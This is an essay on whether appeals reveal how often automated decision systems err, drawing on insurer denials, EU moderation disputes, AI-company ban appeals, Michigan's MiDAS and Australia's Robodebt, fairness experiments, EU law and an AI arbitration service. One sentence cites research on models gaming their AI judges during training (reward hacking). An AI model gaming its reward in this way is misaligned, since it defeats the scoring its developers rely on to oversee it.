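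This drift is an inference from arithmetic, since neither the tennis study nor the baseball study involved a machine retrained on appeals. Developers would also often combine appealed cases with other data, which could even reverse the bias. If they kept all 1,000 refusals from the first group and treated every unappealed one as correct, only 160 people would appear to qualify. The software would lower its estimate from 40 to 16 percent and become more confident in refusing people like them.

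Training on randomly audited cases avoids both problems, because a case's chance of inclusion doesn't depend on whether anyone complained. If auditors checked 200 of the 1,000 refusals, they would typically find between 73 and 87 qualified applicants, enough to show that probably less than half of the 1,000 were qualified. They would need to audit approvals too, or the training data would still include no wrongful ones.

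Developers can also reweight the appealed cases so that each one represents the right number of similar people. If 40 percent of those wrongly refused appeal, and 2 percent of those rightly refused do, each successful appeal should count as 2.5 people and each failed one as 50. The 160 successful appeals then represent 400 people and the 12 failed ones represent 600, which restores the true share of wrongful refusals, 40 percent.

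But reweighting still requires an audit to estimate those appeal rates. It can also be unstable. If chance had produced eight failed appeals instead of 12, the estimate would have risen from 40 to 50 percent, enough for the software to approve the whole group. And reweighting can't reveal wrongful approvals that nobody appeals, because there are no cases to reweight. Developers would do better to set the threshold using audited cases and search the appeals for specific faults, such as a form that the software misreads.

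## Do appeals expose machine error outside sport?

Outside sport, appeals correct many individual decisions but rarely show how often a machine is wrong. The best measurement comes from Michigan, where the state eventually rechecked tens of thousands of unemployment fraud findings that its software had helped make and that nobody had appealed. Appeals had corrected at most about a tenth of the wrong findings. Health insurers, social media platforms and the AI company Anthropic also publish appeal figures, but without a similar recheck, those figures can't show how many errors people did not appeal.

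### Insurers reverse most of the denials that people appeal

About half the people on Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for people over 65, belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. These plans require prior authorization for many treatments, meaning the insurer must approve them before the patient receives them. In 2024 the insurers decided 52.8 million requests and denied 4.1 million (7.7 percent) in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed denials.

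Of every 1,000 denials, people appealed 115, and insurers reversed 93 of those (about four in five) and upheld 22. This doesn't show that four in five of all denials were wrong, because nobody rechecked the other 885. Even if insurers decided every appeal correctly, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9 to 98 percent.

People presumably appeal the denials they expect to overturn, and it is hard to correct for this selection. In traditional Medicare, where the government pays for care directly, people appealed only 1.5 percent of denials for certain medical equipment in 2022 and won 64 percent of those appeals. For ambulance transport, they appealed 20 percent of denials and won 26 percent of the appeals. Equipment suppliers may have chosen their strongest cases, but a low appeal rate did not always go with a high success rate. Hospital outpatient services had a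 low appeal rate (7 percent) and the lowest success rate (22 percent).

An appeal may also succeed because it adds new evidence. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. If a doctor forgets to attach a scan, software that denies the request may be applying the rule correctly, and the insurer should fix the request form before it adjusts the software. An auditor could distinguish missing evidence from software error by judging each case twice, once on the original file and once with the new documents.

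Insurers decide these appeals themselves, and granting them can cost little. An insurer that denied 1,000 requests worth $2,000 each, received 115 appeals and granted them all would still avoid paying $1.77 million. KFF's data don't show that insurers deny requests for this reason. Centene denied 12.3 percent of requests and reversed 95.5 percent of the denials that people appealed. That reversal rate could reflect bad decisions, missing documents or a policy of not contesting appeals.

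The figures show very little about algorithms because the insurers' filings count requests, denials and appeals without identifying which denials began with a machine. KFF lists the use of AI to review requests among the practices that may delay or deny necessary care. In January 2026, the government started its own trial, which uses technologies such as AI to help review requests for selected services in six states. The trial could provide the missing figures if it records what the software recommended in each case.

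KFF later analyzed 2025 data from 14 insurers. MedCity News (2026) reported that Medicare Advantage plans denied 12 percent of standard requests, and Becker's *Where prior authorization stands* put the overturn rate at 67 percent. The overturn rate was 47 percent for Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43 percent for plans sold on the public insurance marketplaces. The Medicare Advantage rate was 81 percent in the 2024 data, but those data covered a different set of insurers and requests, so the drop doesn't show that Medicare Advantage denials improved.

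Comparing insurers' denial rates can raise suspicions without any appeals. A federal inspector general found that rates of denial for skilled nursing care requests ranged from 0.4 to 23 percent across 19 Medicare Advantage insurers, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (2026). Differences between insurers' patients probably don't fully explain a gap that wide, so the insurers at both ends would be good places to start an audit.

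### Platforms often lose by not turning up

In the European Union, people can contest a moderation decision with the platform and can also take it to an independent dispute body. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports European Commission figures showing that by February 2026 users had contested 165 million decisions with the platforms, which reversed about 30 percent of them, or nearly 50 million. The share of decisions appealed depends on the total number made, and a fair total would include decisions to leave reported posts up.

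The independent bodies handle far fewer cases but describe them in more detail. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, in the year to March 2026.

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and upheld the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Reviewed the content and overturned the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
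| Ruled for the user because the platform sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |

The reviewers overturned 59 percent of the cases in which they saw the content, but the rate is 88 percent if we count all cases. The higher figure mostly measures how often platforms failed to supply the evidence. The problem was worst for suspended accounts. More than 5,000 of those disputes were eligible for review, but the platforms sent enough material to decide fewer than 150, and the reviewers overturned about a third of those.

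Even the 59 percent overturn rate depends heavily on what people chose to contest. Almost half the reviewed cases concerned posts reported as hate speech that the platform had left up, and the Centre overturned the platform's decision in 70 percent of those. In the other reviewed cases, it overturned 48 percent.

These disputes can expose errors that favor the person judged, which most appeals miss. A user who wrote a hateful post won't complain that a filter let it through, but the European rules allow the person who reported it to complain.

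User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of the proceedings it concluded in 2025, and in 72.1 percent of those where it examined the substance of the case. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, explains part of the difference. User Rights first sends the complainant's explanation to the platform, which can reverse its decision immediately. Platforms did so in 35.8 percent of completed cases. One platform conceded more than half its cases and another about 2 percent.

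A platform might concede an appeal because the user has supplied context that the original moderator or filter lacked, or because restoring a post is less trouble than defending its removal. Ranking platforms by overturn rate would penalize those that correct mistakes quickly as well as those that make many.

Winning an appeal doesn't guarantee a correction, because the dispute bodies' decisions aren't binding. In User Rights' cases, complainants got what they wanted 69 percent of the time from TikTok but less than 7 percent from Meta's platforms. A detection rate should therefore count the decisions that platforms changed and treat the rulings they ignored as misses.

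Eder and colleagues, two of whom work for User Rights, argue that platforms could use the rulings to adjust the thresholds of their automated systems. That is plausible, but they give no example of a platform that has done so. The published rates also don't separate software from human moderators, so readers can't tell which needs adjusting.

### One AI company's account bans

AI companies face the same problem when they ban users. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published figures on its bans, appeals and reinstatements since 2024. The table uses Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) for the first period and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) for the last. The middle row is from No AI Lockout, a campaign page that reproduces the company's figures.

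| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Share appealed | Reinstated | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3% | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6% | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5% | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose nearly eightfold and reinstatements about 25-fold. Anthropic may have broadened its criteria for bans and caught more innocent users, a single bad rule may have banned many of them at once, or reviewers may have become more lenient. The totals are consistent with all three explanations. A breakdown by the reason for each ban would help to separate them, because a bad rule would produce a cluster of reinstatements for one reason.

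An overturn rate of 10.6 percent doesn't mean that a tenth of the bans were wrong. Some banned accounts probably belong to spammers who open another account instead of appealing, which lowers the share of bans appealed but isn't evidence of how fairly Anthropic treats ordinary users. Some people with good cases may also have given up. Users must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, according to Anthropic's help page.

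New evidence matters here too. Anthropic bans accounts created in countries where it doesn't offer its service, so a user might win an appeal by proving that they live somewhere else, even though the original signals pointed to an unsupported country. The company risks little by granting an appeal when the suspected offense is minor, since it can ban the account again if the trouble continues. Granting one is much riskier when the company suspects someone of planning serious harm, so the overturn rate may vary with the seriousness of the accusation as well as the strength of the evidence.

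Anthropic's safeguards team designs the detection systems and also looks into appeals. The team can therefore fix a faulty rule as soon as it notices one, but it may share the assumptions that produced the fault. The published totals don't separate bans that software made alone from those an employee approved.

### How Michigan's software found fraud

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to find people who had cheated to get benefits. It used simple rules, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes in detail in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. MiDAS compared what claimants and employers had reported, and when the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire.

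Anyone who didn't answer within 10 days online, or 14 days by mail, received a finding of deliberate fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also indicated that they hadn't lied on purpose, and MiDAS had no means of judging intent. Staff made some of the decisions, but they followed the same rules.

A consulting firm, CSG, had suggested that an examiner review the system's recommendations. It had also proposed a questionnaire that made clear people had to respond. The agency's new form omitted the facts behind the accusation and any warning that failing to respond would count as fraud. But CSG also wanted to end what it saw as staff reluctance to make fraud findings.

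Patti Jo Cahoo collected benefits in the first half of 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, and she didn't reply. A year later MiDAS found that she had committed fraud and billed her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. Cahoo conceded that the documents were in her account. She had deleted some of the agency's emails and hadn't read its letters, because she was no longer looking for benefits.

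The agency seems to have known that people weren't looking at their online accounts. A lawyer told Northern Express that he had asked a caseworker why the agency posted its accusations online but mailed the later demand for money, and she gave this as the reason. Some paper notices didn't reach people either. InsuranceNewsNet's *Ruling awaited on class-action suit against UI Agency* describes a state audit which found that the agency kept writing to addresses after the post office had returned its letters.

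People who did receive the decision got two notices with the same title and form number. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid them, but neither explained why it believed they had done anything on purpose. They had 30 days to appeal, and the notices didn't mention that a good excuse could justify a late appeal. If they missed the deadline and didn't pay, MiDAS began the process of seizing their tax refunds, and then the agency took part of their wages.

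### How many findings were wrong

Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making fraud findings automatically in August 2015 and later reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the results by type of decision, and the Small Business Association of Michigan reported the total.

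| Who made the finding | Unappealed cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | 43,928 (70%) |

Accounts of the scandal often give a higher figure, 93 percent. It comes from an earlier review in which the agency reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings, according to Michigan Building Trades. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies the 93 percent to all roughly 60,000 findings, but the final review doesn't support that.

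The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. MiDAS had therefore often identified a real overpayment but wrongly classified it as fraud. An auditor who checked only the payments would have found far fewer errors and missed the false fraud finding that multiplied Cahoo's debt by five.

Only 4,955 fraud cases from the period ended in an appeal, about 7 percent of the total. Even if every one of those appeals succeeded, the detection rate was at most

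4,955 / (4,955 + 43,928) ≈ 10 percent

Judges upheld 8 percent of the unemployment fraud findings appealed to them and reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the rest, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Unusually, the findings that nobody appealed were nearly as bad, with 70 percent wrong. Whether people appealed probably depended more on seeing the notice in time than on the strength of their case.

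The overturn rate was therefore a good warning here, and a random audit of 100 unappealed cases would have confirmed it. With 70 percent of findings wrong, the sample would almost certainly have contained more than 55 errors.

### Why the appeals didn't stop it

The warnings came slowly. By April 2015, a year and a half after MiDAS began, more than 26,000 unemployment appeals of all kinds were waiting for a judge. When a fraud case reached a hearing, the agency often dropped it. John Philo, a lawyer for some of the accused, told Michigan Public (*Rep. Levin*, 2016) that he had seen dozens of hearings at which the official who had signed the finding admitted having no basis for it and dropped the case.

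Each of these concessions applied to one person and left the rule in place. Some didn't help even that person. Blanche Jackson of Detroit, for example, won her appeal and then received a bill for $4,000.

According to Government Technology, many appeal rulings from the time mentioned faulty data that the agency had imported from its old computer system. But a ruling that cleared one claimant did nothing for others with the same bad data, and a finding that nobody appealed became final even if the claimant had never received it. To reopen every case with the same fault, someone would have had to check the cases that were not appealed.

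The agency also had little financial reason to look for errors. Kohl reports that the agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million about a year after MiDAS started. A company that helped build the system later said the state decided to turn it off only "when it got to be a big enough issue in the papers."

A federal court settlement then required the state to suspend collections and review the automated findings. The state refunded $20.8 million after the review, and in January 2024 a court approved another $20 million for about 3,000 people who had sued, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). Michigan law now prohibits fraud findings based only on discrepancies a computer has identified.

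### Robodebt and the rulings nobody challenged

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, shows even more clearly how an organization can lose appeals without changing its rule. The welfare department took each person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's two-week periods and demanded repayment from people who seemed to have earned too much while on benefits. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned $1,000 every two weeks, including the months they were out of work. Michigan sometimes did the same with quarterly wages.

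An appeals tribunal began to question this method in 2016, according to the Australian Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. In March 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, ruled that raising debts from averaged income was unlawful (The Canberra Times). Carney later told a public inquiry that the department normally appealed quickly when a ruling threatened a major policy, but never appealed a ruling against a robodebt (The New Daily, 2023).

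Whatever the department's motive, accepting these defeats meant losing only one debt at a time, whereas losing in a higher court could have ended the scheme. The tribunal had found the fault and explained it in writing, which 210 successful appeals at Facebook did not achieve, yet the department kept sending debt notices based on the same calculation.

The manager of the department's appeals branch told the inquiry that she hadn't read the 2017 ruling, because a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily). That is about 33 decisions per employee. Even if the staff were too busy to read them all, one person could have sorted the department's losses by cause and noticed that income averaging kept coming up. The Australian Government has since acknowledged that institutional checks should have stopped the scheme long before the Federal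 Court found it unlawful.

### Who appeals, and what happens when it gets easier

There is much less evidence on who appeals than on who wins. The Medicare Advantage data group decisions by insurance contract, so they can't show whether poorer or less educated patients appeal less often. Anthropic's page gives only totals. Kohl notes that most people in Michigan fought the agency without a lawyer because they had just lost their jobs, but she doesn't compare their results with those of people who had lawyers.

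Language is another likely barrier. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about posts in most EU languages, but people must fill in the form in one of seven. Lithuania, Cyprus and Slovakia were among the five countries with the most eligible disputes per person, although the form isn't offered in any of their official languages. The ranking doesn't rule out a language barrier, because one active group could account for many disputes in a small country, and people who saw the form and gave up aren't counted.

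Confusing rules also waste people's effort. User Rights rejected 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received in 2025 as inadmissible, about half of those because the law didn't cover that kind of dispute. People with legal help would presumably make that mistake less often.

Appeal rates differ widely between insurers. Within the same federal program, people appealed 19.9 percent of denials at CVS Health but 1.6 percent at Kaiser. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, so its doctors may settle disagreements before anyone files an appeal. Kaiser also had the lowest overturn rate, 51 percent. We would expect a higher rate if its few appeals were the strongest ones.

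Many people appeal when it becomes easier to do so. Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes over suspended accounts in June 2025, and they quickly became its largest category, with more than 14,000 requests by the following March. The requests show demand for review, but they don't show how many suspensions were wrong, because the platforms withheld most of the evidence.

People appealed 7.5 percent of Medicare Advantage denials in 2019 and 11.5 percent in 2024, yet insurers reversed about eight in ten appealed denials throughout. In tennis and baseball, players who challenged more freely usually took on weaker cases and won fewer of them. If the additional Medicare appeals had been much weaker, the overturn rate should have dropped noticeably. It held steady, which suggests that many of the denials people still accept would also be reversed if appealed, though the mix of denials may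 have changed over those five years.

Michigan went furthest by reviewing cases without waiting for appeals, and it corrected almost nine times as many fraud findings as appeals could have. None of these changes was an experiment, because nobody randomly chose who would find it easier to appeal. An insurer could run one cheaply by sending a prefilled appeal form to a random half of the patients it denies. If the extra appeals succeeded as often as the usual ones, it would mean that paperwork had kept patients from appealing wrong denials.

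## Does a right of appeal make automated judgment more legitimate?

Appeals may be worth having even when they correct few errors, if they make people more willing to accept a judge's authority. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that its holder exercises it rightfully. That belief can differ from what a judge deserves. In March 2026, 73 percent of baseball fans told pollsters that they accepted human error as part of umpiring, while Korean players kept complaining about an automated strike zone that had passed their league's tests.

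### What baseball's players and fans chose

In the first half of the 2024 season, Triple-A, the top minor league, used ABS to call every pitch from Tuesday to Thursday. On weekends, umpires made the calls and players could challenge them using ABS. MLB asked players, staff and fans which system they preferred. The first two rows below come from a league memo that ESPN obtained, and the third comes from Michigan Public's *MLB will allow players to challenge balls and strikes starting in 2026* (2025).

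| Who answered | Challenges | Human umpires alone | Machine calls every pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players and other team personnel | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Fans | 47% | 30% | 23% |
| Triple-A players and field staff, in a separate poll | 54% | 38% | 8% |

Neither report gives the number of people surveyed or the wording of the questions. According to the memo, 89 percent of fans wanted six or fewer challenges a game.

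Survey results depend heavily on the choices offered. In 2022, Morning Consult's *Baseball Fans Are Open to the Idea of Robot Umpires* reported support for each system separately. Half of MLB fans supported having a machine call every pitch, and 55 percent supported challenges by managers. Many fans would apparently tolerate full automation but prefer challenges. When MLB asked fans at 2025 spring training games which they would "prefer to see moving forward," 69 percent chose challenges over human umpires, but full automation wasn't an option. In the same survey, 72 percent said ABS was having a positive effect on their experience at the game, which measures enjoyment more than trust.

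The figure on human error comes from Seton Hall Sports Poll's *Strong Support for World Baseball Classic and 2026 MLB Season* (2026), a survey of 1,536 US adults. The pollsters asked whether respondents agreed with the statement "I look forward to seeing the ABS system implemented." Among MLB fans, 42 percent did, down from 45 percent the previous October. The pollsters described support as waning, but a three-point drop could easily be chance, and someone can accept a system without looking forward to it. The survey took place before the first season of challenges, so it can't show how fans felt after watching one.

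Players and fans therefore preferred a challenge system that leaves more errors in place than full automation would. Challenges recovered about a third of the runs lost to wrong calls in 2026, whereas a machine calling every pitch would have prevented nearly all of those losses. A writer at Defector concluded that if umpires' mistakes can and should be corrected so easily, baseball might as well skip the human error and let the automated ball-strike system (ABS) call every pitch.

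Baseball players may prefer challenges to full automation largely because they want to keep the human umpire, not because they value appeals. In both polls of players and staff, human umpires with no challenges at all were far more popular than full automation. When The Athletic asked 134 major leaguers about "robo-umps" calling balls and strikes, 63 percent were against and 17 percent in favor, according to Yardbarker. None of these polls asked whether players would accept a machine's calls if they could appeal to a human, which is the arrangement most like human review of AI.

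Players also had a say in the rules. The committee that adopted ABS included four players, one of whom told Newsday that they voted three to one in favor, reflecting votes held at all 30 clubs. The six owners on the committee could have outvoted them, but MLB had already lowered the automated zone after minor leaguers reported that it was taller than they expected. People who helped shape a system may accept it for that reason, whether or not it lets them appeal.

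Umpires seem to have wanted the opposite of what players wanted. Commissioner Rob Manfred told The New York Times, as quoted in Dodger Blue's *Rob Manfred* (2025), that umpires "were more receptive to using it on every pitch" because then nobody would know what the umpire would have called. This is an executive's impression of a negotiation rather than a survey of umpires, but it makes sense, since a challenge can show a full stadium that the umpire was wrong. A company whose software judges people has a similar reason to dislike appeals.

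### Having an appeal and winning one

In July 2026 the Toronto pitcher Dylan Cease said of baseball's automated ball-strike system (ABS), "I like it when it goes my way," and admitted he didn't like it when it went against him (Field Level Media). If most people react like that, asking successful challengers whether a system is fair reveals little about the value of a right to challenge.

Researchers can separate the two by controlling the outcome. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), participants received a "pass" or "fail" at random and were told an algorithm had decided it. Later researchers cite this experiment as evidence that people judge an algorithm fairer when it gives them the result they wanted.

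Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, held the outcome fixed. All 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional applicant whose bank had used an algorithm to reject a loan application. The researchers randomly varied whether and how Kim could appeal. Some participants read that Kim could not contest the decision because of time constraints. Others read that Kim could object and submit new information for the same system to consider. A third group read that Kim could ask a new human reviewer to decide again using the original information. Nobody learned whether an appeal succeeded, so any difference in the ratings came from having an appeal rather than winning it.

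Participants rated the fairness of the procedure on seven items, such as whether it was consistent and free of bias. Both kinds of appeal raised the average rating, and the researchers detected no difference between them. The option to appeal accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in ratings that the experiment's other factors left unexplained, which is a large effect for a few sentences of text.

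The gain was less impressive on the items about Kim's part in the process. The average ratings, on a scale from −3 to 3, were as follows.

| | No appeal | Same system, new information | New human, same information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim had a voice | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim could influence the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

Even with an appeal, participants on average didn't think Kim had much of a voice or any real influence. The largest improvement was on the item about whether Kim could get the decision corrected. This is unsurprising because one group had just read that there was no way to contest it. Explicitly telling people that the bank refused appeals may also have made that version look worse than an ordinary rejection letter, which might not mention appeals at all.

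Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios raise a larger doubt in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*. In a large online experiment, they tested several ways to appeal social media moderation decisions. Compared with having no appeal, none made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made users feel more in control.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their conflicting results. Participants in the loan study judged a stranger's rejection from a written description, while Vaccaro and colleagues studied how users experienced contesting a decision and analyzed the appeals those users wrote. An appeal may look better in a description than it feels to someone who has to use it. Opinions of Facebook may also be harder to change than opinions of an imaginary bank. *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram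 and TikTok* examines the experiences of people who had lost posts or accounts, including activists and sex educators, and reports troubling loopholes in the automated appeals they had to use. Together, these studies suggest that offering an appeal can make a decision seem fairer to an onlooker, but they give little reason to expect it to satisfy the person the decision went against.

### Why people want a human reviewer

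Older research on human decisions found that people consider an appeal fairer when someone new decides it, according to *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021). The loan experiment seems to contradict this, because appealing to the same system did about as well as appealing to a new human. But Kim could submit new information only to the original system, so a preference for the human reviewer may have canceled out a preference for adding evidence. Letting Kim submit new information to the human reviewer as well would have settled the question.

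Participants rated the appeal to a new human as more ethical, which is one hint that the reviewer mattered, though this was one of many unplanned comparisons. When asked what would make the process fairer, 75 of the 267 participants wanted more human involvement.

People may want a human reviewer for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, proposed that people see human reviewers as easier to influence toward the result they want. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives also had a stronger preference for human review. A reviewer who is easier to persuade may correct more errors but also reverse more correct decisions, and the preference for human review doesn't depend on which effect is larger.

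Involving a human in the original decision has a less certain effect on how people see it. In the loan experiment, having an employee check the cases where the algorithm was unsure made no detectable difference to perceived fairness. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues asked 223 people about a city looking for illegal holiday rentals. Participants thought a human working with an AI was more able and more benevolent than an AI alone. But they were judging a description, and a system that seems more able may not be more accurate. Most of the bail judges in the earlier study made worse decisions when they overrode their algorithm.

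### What European law guarantees

European law gives people certain rights whether or not appeals improve their opinion of the system. The main provisions are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the AI Act.

| Provision | Decisions covered | What a person can demand | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a way to contest the decision | May 25, 2018 |
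| DSA, Article 20 | Online platforms' moderation decisions, including decisions to leave reported posts up | A free complaint to the platform, for at least six months after the decision | February 17, 2024 |
| DSA, Article 21 | The same decisions | A nonbinding ruling from a certified independent body | February 17, 2024 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Harmful decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2, 2026, in the original Act |

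The largest platforms had to comply with the DSA from late August 2023. Most small platforms are exempt from these two articles. A platform can use software to help decide complaints but can't leave them to software alone, and qualified staff must supervise the process.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, depends on those rules to define which systems count as high-risk, so a delay could leave the right with little practical effect until the rules apply. Article 86 provides only an explanation, so people who want a decision changed need a right of appeal under another law.

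Article 22 covers only decisions made solely by automated means, so a bank that has an employee make the final decision can fall outside it, provided that the employee's involvement is more than a formality. The bank might then no longer have to offer an appeal, which made a detectable difference to perceived fairness in the loan experiment, while human involvement in the initial decision did not. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

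It is also not always clear what people may contest. Pursuit, a University of Melbourne magazine, lists three possibilities: the data, the way the algorithm used it, and the decision to use an algorithm at all. An organization could satisfy a narrow reading of the right by checking only that the software ran as designed, even if the design was bad.

### Reassurance without correction

The loan experiment also illustrates the main objection to using appeals to win acceptance. Participants rated the bank's procedure as fairer when it offered an appeal, although they had no evidence that the bank had ever reversed a decision. A bank that rejected every appeal could have shown them the same description and received the same ratings.

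Explanations can reassure people in the same way. Participants who learned how much each fact about Kim had counted and what would have led to approval thought the bank had informed Kim much more fairly. But the explanation gave them no way to check whether the algorithm had judged Kim's risk correctly.

Suppose two agencies each make 500 wrong decisions a year. The first advertises an appeal process, and 50 of the people it has wronged use it and win. The second has no appeals, but its auditors find a faulty rule behind 300 of the errors and remove it. The first leaves 450 people with a wrong decision and the second leaves 200. Someone who read a short description of each agency might well consider the first fairer.

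Appeals can help a bad rule survive. The people most likely to complain to a newspaper or a court are probably also the most likely to appeal, so granting their appeals quiets the organization's most troublesome critics while leaving the rule in place for everyone else. Australia's welfare department may have prolonged Robodebt this way by accepting defeat in individual cases.

Despite this objection, someone may reasonably want a chance to answer an accusation even if it rarely changes the result, just as baseball players may prefer a less accurate game with umpires in it. But the more a wrong decision can hurt someone, the less a feeling of fairness makes up for it. An umpire's mistake sets a team back a fraction of a run, while Michigan's software billed innocent people for fraud.

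### Making the difference visible

Defenders of appeals can reply that an organization can make its handling of errors public. Abiri recommends public rulebooks, stated reasons, published timelines for review, logs of changes to the rules, and remedies that fix the rule as well as the individual outcome. Outsiders could then tell the two agencies apart, because the first agency's log would show the same kind of appeal repeatedly succeeding under an unchanged rule, while the second's would show when it removed the fault.

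Baseball comes close to this standard. The public can see both the results of challenges and the tracking data for pitches nobody challenged. Anyone who thinks players correct too few errors can use the league's data to argue for more challenges or for full automation.

Article 15 of the DSA requires some of the same openness. Platforms must publish reports on the complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse, along with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The error rate is the more useful figure if the platform estimates it from a random audit rather than from successful appeals. It would be easier to believe if an independent auditor rechecked some of the sampled decisions.

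Publishing all this could make people trust a system less, at least at first. Michigan's agency would have lost a good deal of public confidence in 2014 if it had reported that most of its unappealed fraud findings were wrong. That would have been better than three more years of people believing, or failing to disprove, that they owed the money. An organization with good results would gain from publishing them, so people could reasonably suspect one that advertised its appeals but kept its error rate secret.

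Abiri argues that court-like appeals, such as those to Meta's Oversight Board, can justify how a platform applies its rules but not why the company should hold so much power over public speech. A user might agree that Meta had applied a rule accurately, given clear reasons and corrected its mistakes promptly. The user could still object that, unlike baseball's players, who got a vote, the people who live under the rule were never asked whether they wanted it.

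## How should appeals work when AI judges at scale?

An AI judge can make far more decisions than people can recheck. Anthropic, for example, received nearly 400,000 appeals against account bans in half a year. An organization with that many appeals has to choose which decisions people will review, and each review has to do more than correct one case.

### Where AI already judges

Much AI judging happens inside AI companies, where one model scores the answers of a model in training, and the training process makes high-scoring behavior more common. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had the judge vote eight times on every answer and used the average as the score.

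Software also screens social media posts, user accounts and loan applications. At the 2025 meeting of ICLR, a machine learning conference, an AI system checked peer reviews of papers for vague comments, misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks, according to *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026). *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) warns that reviewers who receive AI suggestions may defer to them.

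AI now drafts legal decisions too. In arbitration, two sides agree to let a neutral person, rather than a court, settle their dispute. The American Arbitration Association opened its AI Arbitrator on November 3, 2025, for construction disputes between two parties that an arbitrator could decide from documents alone. It had trained the system on its past construction awards and on examples labeled by experts, according to its launch statement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The service now also takes commercial cases, and both sides must agree to use it.

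### How the AI Arbitrator works

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the party bringing the claim pays $2,500, and both sides submit arguments and evidence. An AI summarizes these, the parties comment on the summaries, and the AI drafts an award with brief reasons. A human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and normally has to finish within five business days of the parties' comments.

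Every case therefore gets a human review without anyone having to spot an error. But the parties see only the final award, not the AI's draft or its analysis of the key issues, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page. A builder who loses can't tell whether the arbitrator worked through the case or just signed the draft. The builder has ten business days to ask for corrections to clerical, typographical or calculation errors, but the arbitrator can't reconsider the decision itself.

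The AI also picks an arbitrator from the association's roster to review its draft. Either party can object on grounds such as bias, and the association then replaces the arbitrator. The association should check that the AI doesn't favor arbitrators who rarely change its drafts.

There is little evidence yet of how well this works. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not produced its first award by March 2026, partly because both sides must consent. The association now reports "early results" of 20 to 25 percent faster resolution and cost savings of at least 35 percent in construction cases. The law firm had quoted almost the same figures before the tool had produced any awards, so they probably began as estimates. The figures also don't measure accuracy.

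Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, worries that arbitrators will turn into checkers of AI drafts and accept them too readily. A court or tribunal in Canada has already set aside an award because the arbitrator relied too much on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone would detect such reliance without an obvious sign, such as an invented citation. The American association could help by keeping each draft and a record of the arbitrator's changes. It could also have a second arbitrator decide some cases without seeing the draft, which would show how much the drafts influence results.

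### Four differences from sport

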